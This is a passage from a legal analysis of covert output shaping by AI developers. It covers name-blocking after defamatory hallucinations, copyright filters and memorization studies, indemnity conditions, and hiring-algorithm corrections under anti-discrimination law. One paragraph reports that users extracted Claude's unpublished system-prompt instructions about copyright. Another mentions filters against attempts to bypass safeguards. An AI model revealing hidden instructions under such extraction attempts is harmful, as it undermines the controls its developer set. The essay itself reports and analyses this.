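A developer could instead filter the accusation rather than the name, but this is harder because the model can word an accusation in many ways. Suppose a chatbot mentions a man in 1,000 answers a month, and 50 of them repeat a false accusation. A filter aimed at the accusation catches 90 percent of the false answers and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others. It lets 5 false answers through and blocks 19 harmless ones. A filter on the name blocks every false answer that names him, but also all 950 harmless ones.

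These figures are invented, but they show why a developer worried about lawsuits might prefer the cruder tool. Any of the 5 remaining falsehoods could lead to a suit, whereas the 950 lost answers would have brought in almost no revenue. Wu identified the same difference in incentives in collateral censorship. Techdirt calls blocking names perhaps the least costly way to avoid "nuisance legal threats", though not a sustainable one, since the list grows with every complaint and affects more people who share the names on it.

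### A duty to block after notice

In *Large Libel Models?*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh tentatively argues that an AI company may act with actual malice if someone tells it about a particular falsehood and it refuses to act. He works through the argument in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

When a company designs a model, it is very unlikely to know that the model will defame a particular person. If that person, whom Volokh calls R.R., writes to say that the chatbot is attributing invented quotations to real publications and reporting a federal prosecution that never took place, the company can check this with a few searches. It then knows that the statements are probably false, and if it lets the chatbot keep making them, it is acting with actual malice.

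Volokh compares the company to a reporter who publishes a story after its subject has said it is wrong. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, the US Supreme Court held that a newspaper could be liable when nobody there had listened to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused. Bookstores and newsstands can likewise be liable once they know a publication they sell is defamatory.

To meet the duty, the company would add software that checks answers against a table of known falsehoods. Volokh accepts that this would block some harmless answers and miss some false ones, but he thinks the law should require only reasonable steps. He would not require the company to investigate when a credible source made the accusation and its subject disputes it. After notice, the company would have to take reasonable steps to block the statement to avoid liability for knowing defamation, and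 those steps would be enough.

The Harvard tort scholar John Goldberg found most of this persuasive. In a response that Volokh quotes in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he agreed that AI companies are more exposed than traditional internet platforms but thought the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim".

The company would satisfy the duty whether or not users knew about the block. R.R. would probably find out, because he can ask the chatbot about himself. Other users would have no such reason to check, and telling them would give the company no extra protection. If speed matters, the company also has reason to filter the whole name, because that is the fastest tool it has.

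But the duty would not make openness especially risky for the company either. Volokh expects few people to try to evade such a filter, because most of the damage comes from people who search for a name to learn the truth. The company would reveal little by admitting that it knew of the falsehood, since R.R.'s letter already proves that it knew. Its main legal reason for silence would probably be that announcing a block might encourage others to demand one, including people who want to suppress accurate reports. A company that finds blocking cheaper than investigating may grant their requests.

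A visible block would make this kind of abuse easier to catch, because a journalist who saw it could ask why a politician's name had disappeared. The label could leave out the accusation and say only that the company restricts answers about some people, much as search engines have used general notices about links removed under European privacy law. Volokh's proposal doesn't require such a label, but it could include one without weakening the protection for R.R.

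### How warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*

Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia court. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied, falsely, that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl doubted the answer and found within 90 minutes that it was made up.

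In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the ruling as resting on three independent grounds. OpenAI's warnings contributed to two of them.

The first was that the answer did not communicate "actual facts" to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. He knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about errors. AEI, a think tank, adds that ChatGPT told him it could not open the link he had given it.

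The second ground was that Walters did not prove fault. The court treated him as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters offered no evidence in reply. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's finding that OpenAI made substantial efforts to avoid such errors and to warn users about them. Walters also failed to prove negligence. The court refused to hold a company negligent merely for releasing a chatbot it knew could make mistakes, since no developer could meet that standard.

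The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered none.

The decision is evidence that defamation law can reward disclosure, though OpenAI had disclosed a weakness in its product rather than a change to its answers. Its efforts to reduce hallucinations were a form of output shaping, and describing them in court helped the company. But an expert can describe such work to a judge years later, whether or not users ever heard about it. *Walters* therefore gives developers reason to warn users about errors and keep good records of their attempts to prevent them, but much less reason to tell users that a filter has removed somebody's name.

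The case is also a weak precedent. Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, and Goldman considers the suit so poor that it offers only limited lessons. He notes that if a general warning always defeated a claim, all litigation of this kind would end. Volokh has argued that such warnings do not rule out liability.

### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August. It also hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot, according to The Verge's report *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

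Starbuck's appointment covered much more than the false statement about him. A model can invent an account of one man's conduct without having any political slant, and a developer trying to reduce slant may change answers to questions that have nothing to do with him. The settlement therefore gave a litigant a possible way to influence the answers other people receive.

Press accounts of Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta don't identify any specific answer, instruction or training method that Meta changed on his advice. His advisory role was public, so users could learn that Meta was working on political bias, but not what rule it would follow. The case shows that a defamation suit can lead to talks about how a model's outputs are shaped, but it isn't evidence that Meta made a covert change.

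### The cases against Google

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, seeking $15 million. He complained of 22 statements made between August and October of that year, including false claims that he had been accused of raping a minor and had shot a man in the leg. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Google told reporters most of the allegations concerned hallucinations by Bard, its earlier chatbot, and that it had addressed those hallucinations in 2023. A spokesperson added that hallucinations are a known problem "which we disclose and work hard to minimize".

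In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users. Adams replied that the Georgia court in *Walters* had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she did not yet know what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were, or who had seen them. A developer may therefore have to go through expensive litigation before it gets credit for a warning.

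Notice to Google was also important. Starbuck had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and his letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams did not know what the letters said, but she thought they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted and did nothing, which could help prove actual malice. This is close to Volokh's reasoning. It was enough only to let the case continue, since Delaware law requires a claim at this stage to be possible, not likely.

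Starbuck also accuses Google of covertly shaping outputs. He says it deliberately engineered its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike, and his source is an admission he says the AI made. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The admission is very weak evidence of what Google did. A model that generates false criminal records can also generate a false confession, and ChatGPT could not explain why it had been unable to write "David Mayer". Google's internal records would be far better evidence, and the ruling gives Starbuck a chance to request them.

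Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries included a false claim that the state attorney general had sued the company, and according to the complaint, none of the cited sources contained that claim. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had canceled because of what they found on Google.

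The complaint cites one lost contract worth $150,000, and Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of real losses. A private claimant can generally win by proving negligence, so Google may be liable for falsehoods that nobody had reported to it. That gives developers a reason to prevent errors about everyone, which they cannot do by blocking a list of names. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline. The judge did not decide whether Google was liable.

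A regional court in Munich went further on May 28, 2026, when it held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that linked two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that Google alone controlled the system, and that some of the claims appeared in none of the pages the overviews cited, so the publishers had no other website to sue over them. The publishers had complained to Google twice, but a search on February 10 still produced much the same summary.

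The Munich court did not accept Google's labeling of the summaries as AI-generated as a defense. It reasoned that casual readers tend to believe a complete answer, and that publishers are responsible for a claim even if readers could have checked it. If other courts agree, a general warning will protect developers much less than it did in *Walters*.

The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google could most safely comply by showing no AI summary when someone searches for the publishers. Users would see ordinary search results and might never realize anything was missing, so the block would be even less noticeable than ChatGPT's error message. The order, as reported, does not require Google to tell them. The ruling is preliminary, and Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reported that Google planned to appeal.

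### Blocking or correcting under European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply even when a false statement harms nobody's reputation. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected or, in some circumstances, data erased. Techdirt suggests that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name because he used the GDPR to request deletion, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

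noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has challenged OpenAI's preference for blocking. In April 2024, it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date. It could block answers about the complainant, but only by blocking other information about them as well. A public figure who wants people to know the right birthday gains nothing from a chatbot that cannot discuss them.

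noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. It mixed this invention with true details, including his home town and the number of his children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer called him a murderer. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model, and that OpenAI could not satisfy the law with a disclaimer or by hiding the error from users. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

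A developer's third choice is to have the model search the web. The model may still contain the error, but it answers from current pages, so the user can get accurate information and people who share the name can still use the chatbot. Searching is less reliable than a name filter because the pages may be wrong or the model may misread them, as Wolf River says happened with Google's summaries.

The GDPR gives people a right to ask what data a company holds about them, so a developer may have to tell Holmen about a restriction that it has not announced to anyone else. For other users, an undisclosed block is worse than an undisclosed correction. They lose little by not knowing that ChatGPT used to give the wrong birthday if it now gives the right one, but if it stops at a name, they lose the whole answer and don't know why.

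## Copyright and the suppression of copied text and images

ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen may have stayed in the model after users stopped seeing it. Copied books and songs can remain in the same way, and copyright owners have more reason to care, because the text left in the model may itself be an unlawful copy.

A language model mostly learns general patterns from its training data, but it also learns some passages well enough to repeat them word for word, which researchers call memorization. Training has adjusted the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that each word of the passage is very likely to follow the words before it.

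### How much of a book a model can hold

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They tested the models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. They chose 100 at random, and the other 100 included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

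The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, taking a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability of the next correct token, given everything before it. Exact matches are hard to produce by chance. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 percent probability would reproduce all 50 tokens only about 0.5 percent of the time.

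Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least one in a thousand. To check that threshold, they ran the test on books published after the models were trained. In one of these, a 2025 novel, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations met the threshold. The most likely of the other passages had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

The table shows how much of two novels the models would reproduce, in pieces, at two higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

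| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

As with *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized little of most of the 200 books. Across Books3, it had memorized only about 0.6 percent of the sampled passages, but it had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. A developer can therefore truthfully say that memorization is rare even when its model contains almost all of a particular author's novel. Developers' choices also affect how much a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4 percent for a DeepSeek model of similar size and 6 percent for one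 from Alibaba.

Few people would use this test to get a free novel, because they would already need half the book. Cooper and colleagues also studied models that only continue a text, without a commercial chatbot's filters and instructions. Their figures measure what the weights contain, which may be very different from what a chatbot's users see.

### Why developers suppress the copy and leave the text

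Removing a book from a finished model is difficult. The developer can leave it out of the training data and retrain, but this is expensive, and famous passages may survive because other websites quote them. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce widely quoted lines in one of the test books. Unlearning costs less than retraining but may leave traces of the book. As with blocked names, a filter or an instruction against quoting takes much less work.

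US copyright law gives developers another reason to prefer that option. If a model produces no copied outputs, a claim based on them fails, and the developer can more easily defend the training. Cooper and colleagues think a developer has a strong fair use argument if its model memorizes text but generates only noninfringing answers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that books remain in the weights of leading models even after training meant to stop the models from reciting them. It also reports that courts have counted adequate safeguards in favor of fair use.

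Two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that particular developers' training on books was fair use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), one judge ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated copies, and the other warned that much AI training would not qualify. Music publishers now suing Anthropic say those rulings don't help it, because the plaintiffs in the earlier cases had not shown any infringing output.

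As in *Walters*, a developer can rely on its safeguards in court without having told its users about them.

### Visible filters and unpublished instructions

GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, has a filter that programmers can see and control. The filter compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with public code on GitHub. Programmers can block matches, or allow them and see links to the original code and its license. If they block matches, matching suggestions don't appear, so they know the rule but may not notice when Copilot applies it.

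Google discloses more about individual answers in its Gemini API, which other companies use to build apps with its models. When Gemini stops because an answer repeats existing material too closely, the API returns the reason "RECITATION". The company that built the app can see this reason, but the app's users see it only if the company shows it to them.

Anthropic has disclosed only some of its instructions to Claude about copyright. It publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps in its release notes, but in May 2025 the published prompt for Claude 4 omitted the instructions for tools such as web search. Users extracted the missing instructions, which Willison discussed on his blog. They told Claude to include at most one quotation per answer, keep it under 15 words, and never reproduce song lyrics. If a user asked whether an answer was fair use, Claude was to explain the concept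 in general terms and say that it was not a lawyer. It was never to apologize for or admit to copyright infringement, even if accused.

The wording is unusually good evidence that liability was a reason for the change. Anthropic was already defending a lawsuit over lyrics, and an instruction about admissions has an obvious legal purpose. There is less evidence that Anthropic hid the instructions because of liability, since it left out the tool instructions as a group, including many unrelated to copyright.

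The ban on admissions doesn't prevent copying, so it is harder to defend than the limit on quotations. Still, a chatbot doesn't know how its developer acquired a text and may agree with a user who accuses it of theft. Such an admission would be about as reliable as the one Robby Starbuck says he got from Google's AI. But the instruction on fair use already told Claude to say that it couldn't judge the question, which would have avoided misleading anyone. The extra ban therefore looks like a precaution against lawsuits.

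### Indemnities that require filters

Companies that build products on somebody else's model worry that copyright owners will sue them over its answers. To reassure such customers, Microsoft promises in its Customer Copyright Commitment to defend them and pay any adverse judgment, but only if they have used the safeguards it requires.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions for Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models:

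- The product's system prompt, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt, must direct the model to prevent copyright infringement.
- The customer must test the product for copied material, deal with any significant continuing reproduction, and keep a report that it can give Microsoft if somebody makes a claim.
- Products that generate open-ended text must block text that matches protected material. They must also run a filter against attempts to bypass the safeguards.
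- Products that generate code must run the same bypass filter and either block matching code or label it. A customer that chooses labels must comply with the license cited.

These conditions took effect in December 2023. Microsoft later specified that when a product shows an answer before the filter has finished checking it, the indemnity doesn't cover any text the filter then flags as copied. For GitHub products, the customer must set the duplicate filter to block matches or comply with the licenses it cites.

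How much a user learns about copied output depends on whether it is code or text. A programmer can often use public code lawfully by following its license, so a label is useful. A person who receives a page of a novel usually has no license to follow, and Microsoft requires the customer to block such text.

An indemnity leads companies that might never have thought about copyright to change their chatbots' outputs. Suppose a travel agency builds a chatbot on Azure. To keep Microsoft's indemnity, it adds an instruction about copyright and turns on the filters. Microsoft publishes these conditions but doesn't require the agency to tell its customers, who may not know that the chatbot uses Azure. The agency has a clear legal motive for changing the outputs. If it doesn't mention the change, that may be because it had no reason to, since Microsoft will pay whether or not the customers know.

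### *Concord* and the agreement to keep guardrails

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics without permission and that Claude repeated the lyrics to users. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues, partly to require Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against copied output.

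The two sides settled that request in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved on January 2, 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its guardrails and apply them consistently to new models. It may change the guardrails as long as it doesn't materially weaken them. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting past the guardrails, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining how and when it will address the problem or stating that it won't.

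The agreement made it public that the guardrails exist, but the two sides did not describe how they work. When the guardrails fail, the publishers are entitled to a detailed answer, but users are not. Universal told Music Business Worldwide that the measures amounted to "effectively acknowledging the merits" of its claims, but the agreement Anthropic signed states that it is not an admission of liability.

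In March 2025, Lee refused the publishers' remaining request, to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. She found no proof of irreparable harm to their licensing market (Brittain, 2025). She also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, partly because the publishers had not shown that it knew of any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025).

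The publishers then argued that Anthropic did know, because the guardrails, which examined users' prompts and Claude's answers, must have alerted it to particular cases of copied lyrics. Anthropic objected that a system designed to prevent infringement could not "somehow create actual knowledge of infringement", as Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren't proof of infringement says Anthropic as judge spanks AI company* (2025) reports. In October 2025, Lee let the claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that she found the publishers' theory plausible but did not decide whether it was true.

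Lee's ruling could make developers wary of software that records every copied passage it catches. But the ruling gives them little reason to hide such software from users, because the publishers relied on what Anthropic's guardrails detected, not on Anthropic's announcements about them.

Whether the lawsuit caused Anthropic's guardrails depends partly on when Anthropic added them, which is disputed. In the October 2025 ruling, Lee accepted for the time being that the guardrails existed before the suit, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*. That timing helped the publishers argue that the company knew about the copying. Five months later, the publishers described the guardrails as "after-the-fact" in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers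 ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), their position is that Anthropic added the guardrails only after the suit. Both accounts could be partly right if Anthropic began with weak safeguards and strengthened them later.

The publishers want Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic infringed the copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs. They say their investigators obtained exact or nearly exact copies of all 499 by asking Claude for them. Anthropic wants a ruling that the training was fair use. Lee heard both sides on October 21, 2026, but did not decide. At a hearing on October 30, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November a judge dismissed the publishers' separate claims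 over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again.

### Ultraman and the order to block images

In China, the Guangzhou Internet Court went further than the *Concord* agreement by ordering a company to prevent copying. The company ran Tab, an AI platform that produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman when users typed the name. On February 8, 2024, the court ordered the company to adopt technical measures to stop users from generating infringing images, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). The court also awarded 10,000 yuan, which Yeni Şafak converted to about $1,389.

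The platform had already blocked some keywords, but the claimant showed at trial that it still produced similar pictures. The court found the filters inadequate, according to Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*. The court refused to order the company to delete Ultraman images from the training data because the company had obtained them from an unrelated service provider. The order therefore covered the system's outputs and did not require changes to the model.

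The court also said that the platform should have labeled its pictures as AI-generated, so that people would not mistake them for the rights holder's originals. Users would not learn from such a label that the platform had blocked a character or altered their request, so the company could obey the whole order while keeping its blocklist secret.

The judgment has taken legal effect, according to Mondaq. Hogan Lovells reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court decided another case in September 2024 on whether an AI platform is liable for infringing output. Gowling WLG describes Chinese law as based on fault and says that filters, takedown procedures and prominent warnings all count in a provider's favor. A provider in China therefore has a legal reason to make its warnings and complaint channels visible, but no such reason to make its filters visible.

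### *GEMA* and the copy inside the model

A filter offers much less protection under the reasoning of the Regional Court of Munich. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had repeated large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. In November 2025, the court ruled that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright and that the lyrics memorized in the models separately did so too, as CEPIC's *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025) reports.

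The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and run the models. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court also thought the original elements of the lyrics remained recognizable in the outputs. Changing a few words would therefore not have solved OpenAI's problem.

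The court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. An output filter would satisfy only the first demand. To meet the second, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the models or run the models outside Germany, and users might not notice either change.

Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that OpenAI must also give GEMA information and pay damages. According to TechnoLlama, GEMA may publish parts of the judgment in the press, so the public can learn that a court found copying. But none of these remedies requires OpenAI to tell users when it withholds a lyric. The ruling is not final. The case summary lists it as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a related case,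 C-250/25, is before the EU's highest court.

### Preventing a copy or hiding one

If a novelist asks a chatbot for the first chapter of her book and gets it word for word, she has good evidence that the developer copied the book. If a filter had blocked the chapter, she might never have considered suing. Critics can fairly say that the filter hid the evidence, though the developer can reply that it was obeying the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so", and the publishers quote this testimony against the company.

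The developer's reply is convincing if the novelist objects to the chatbot giving away her chapters, because the filter prevents that harm and there is no infringing answer for it to conceal. Her position is different if she objects to the copy inside the model, which the Munich court would treat as a continuing infringement despite the filter. Cooper and colleagues report that American courts have so far been unreceptive to the claim that a model is itself an infringing version of the books in its training data, but they think their results could support that claim for some models and some books.

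A filter also removes less evidence if the novelist has already sued, because a claimant in court can demand old records, which a new filter does not change. In *Concord*, the publishers found the word "lyric" in more than 170,000 records of Claude's prompts and answers from nine days before their suit. They also found that an Anthropic co-founder had asked Claude for the words of Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row". Anthropic replied that the publishers had not alleged that Claude's answer infringed.

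An author who hasn't sued has far less evidence of whether a model has memorized her book. If the developer has released the weights, researchers can test for the book the way Cooper and colleagues did, but outsiders generally can't run that test on a model kept on the developer's servers. She can't tell from a refusal whether the model has memorized her book, and since models memorize very little of most books, she can't assume that the filter is hiding text from hers.

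In an allegation that comes closer to concealment, the publishers also say Anthropic prepared its training data with a tool that removed more copyright notices than the alternatives did, so that Claude would repeat lyrics without the notices. Lee let this claim proceed as well. If it is true, Anthropic's choice left the copying in place and made it harder to recognize, whereas a filter that blocks the lyrics at least prevents one of the harms the publishers complain about.

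A notice could preserve some of the evidence. If a chatbot displayed "blocked because this matches a published novel", the novelist and her lawyer would know that the model had produced her text. That is a drawback of disclosure for the developer, yet GitHub gives programmers much the same information when it links a suggestion to the original code. Its customers need the link to check the license and keep their indemnity. A chatbot's users seldom expect a lawsuit over a song lyric, so they have less reason to demand a notice that would mainly help the songwriter.

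## Anti-discrimination law and the risk of correcting outputs openly

A developer doesn't break the law by blocking a song lyric or a false accusation, but correcting how a model treats race or sex can itself be illegal. If an employer's software rejects Black applicants far more often than white ones, the rejected applicants may have a disparate impact claim. If the employer responds by adding points to every Black applicant's score, white applicants may have a disparate treatment claim. Companies therefore have a stronger reason for secrecy here than under defamation or copyright law, because announcing the correction might disclose a violation.

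### Liability in both directions

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal statute on employment discrimination. A disparate impact case under it has up to three steps. First, the claimants must show that a particular practice, such as a test, screens out one group much more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the claimants can win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

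Congress wrote these steps into the statute in 1991. The same act banned the simplest remedy, which is to adjust test scores by group. Many state employment offices had done this during the 1980s by reporting scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with different raw scores could receive the same percentile. The act made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even if the employer tells applicants about the adjustment.

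Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 90 jobs, and software gives each a score. The employer hires everyone who scores at least 70, 60 from A and 30 from B. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. Here, group B's rate is 30%, half of group A's 60%. The table compares some ways to fill the same 90 jobs, using invented figures.

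| Method | Hired from A | Hired from B | B's rate as a share of A's | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 70 | 60 | 30 | 50% | Disparate impact, unless the employer can justify the score |
| A cutoff of 74 for A and 65 for B | 45 | 45 | 100% | Breach of the 1991 ban |
| One cutoff of 55, then a lottery | 50 | 40 | 80% | A claim that the employer chose the method because of race or sex |
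| A different score with one cutoff | 50 | 40 | 80% | The same claim, though the employer can also defend the score on its merits |

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that tried to avoid the first risk after seeing test results. New Haven, Connecticut, had tested 118 firefighters for promotion. Under the city's rules, no Black candidate scored high enough to be eligible for any of the 15 vacancies. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

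The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large disparity was not enough. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and it lacked strong evidence of either. The city had debated the exam results in public meetings, so the firefighters could easily prove why it discarded them.

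A cautious lawyer might conclude that New Haven should have said less. The federal rule that keeps evidence of some later repairs from a jury would not help in a case like this, because an applicant who loses a job because of a correction is suing over the correction itself.

But a secret adjustment breaks the 1991 ban just as an announced one does, and hiding it can strengthen the case against the company. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation of its decision. The double bind therefore makes it riskier to disclose a change and also raises the penalty if a hidden one is discovered.

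### The argument that these rules reward disguise

The worry that such rules lead institutions to disguise what they do comes from college admissions. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan policy that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. The same day, it upheld the law school's policy, which considered race when reviewing each applicant but assigned it no points.

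In her *Gratz* dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg expected colleges to keep seeking diverse classes whatever the Court decided, and to use "camouflage" if they could not do it openly. She preferred Michigan's disclosed point system to "winks, nods, and disguises". Justice David Souter, also dissenting, objected to a rule under which those who "hide the ball" would win.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied that Ginsburg was asking the Court to change the Constitution to fit the universities' conduct instead of requiring them to obey it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the Court should allow a practice because people will otherwise do it secretly, but it doesn't show that her prediction was wrong.

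Chan and Eyster's *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?* (2003) models an admissions office that values both academic quality and diversity, and chooses applicants from two racial groups with different average qualifications. If the office is allowed to consider race, it admits the best applicants from each group, but if it isn't, it adopts a rule that partly ignores everyone's qualifications.

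With separate cutoffs, the employer in the table hires the 45 highest scorers from each group. With the lottery, 90 people from A and 72 from B pass the lower cutoff and have an equal chance at the 90 jobs. Someone who scored 56 may therefore get a job while someone who scored 95 does not, and group B gets fewer jobs on average than it would with separate cutoffs. Chan and Eyster find that banning affirmative action in college admissions reduces diversity and can also lower the quality of the admitted class.

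Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2008), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, study a different substitute for race. A college can give more weight to traits that correlate with race, such as family background, and less to traits that predict grades. Using data from seven elite colleges, they estimate that this approach reduces academic performance four to five times as much as considering race directly does.

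Both models predict indirect methods, but these need not be secret. Texas, for example, put its plan to admit top students from every high school into a public statute. An institution that does this has disclosed the change and its rule, even if it says little about its purpose, so the AI equivalent would not be covert output shaping as defined here. The risk of concealment is greater with software, because outsiders usually cannot tell that a developer has retrained a hiring model to rely on substitutes for race.

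Disguising a correction also offers less legal protection than it once might have. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court decision that largely ended race-conscious admissions, Chief Justice John Roberts warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

An employer or developer can often reduce a disparity without adjusting anyone's score. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out that many different models can predict an outcome about equally well while rejecting different people. A developer can train several versions, measure each one's accuracy and its selection rates by group, and release the one with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough. Black and colleagues argue that companies in employment, housing and credit should have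 a duty to do this.

Suppose a résumé-screening model marks applicants down for career gaps. Women have more such gaps, and the developer finds that gaps don't predict job performance. The developer removes the variable and applies the new model to everyone with the same cutoff. The developer used data about sex to test the model, but the model doesn't use it to score applicants.

*Ricci* gives this approach some support. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers a fair opportunity to people of every race. New Haven erred by discarding the results after candidates had studied for and taken the exam. A developer that tests its model before release has a better argument than New Haven had, and dated records of the tests would help prove when it ran them. That gives the developer a reason to document a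 correction, though not necessarily to publish the document.

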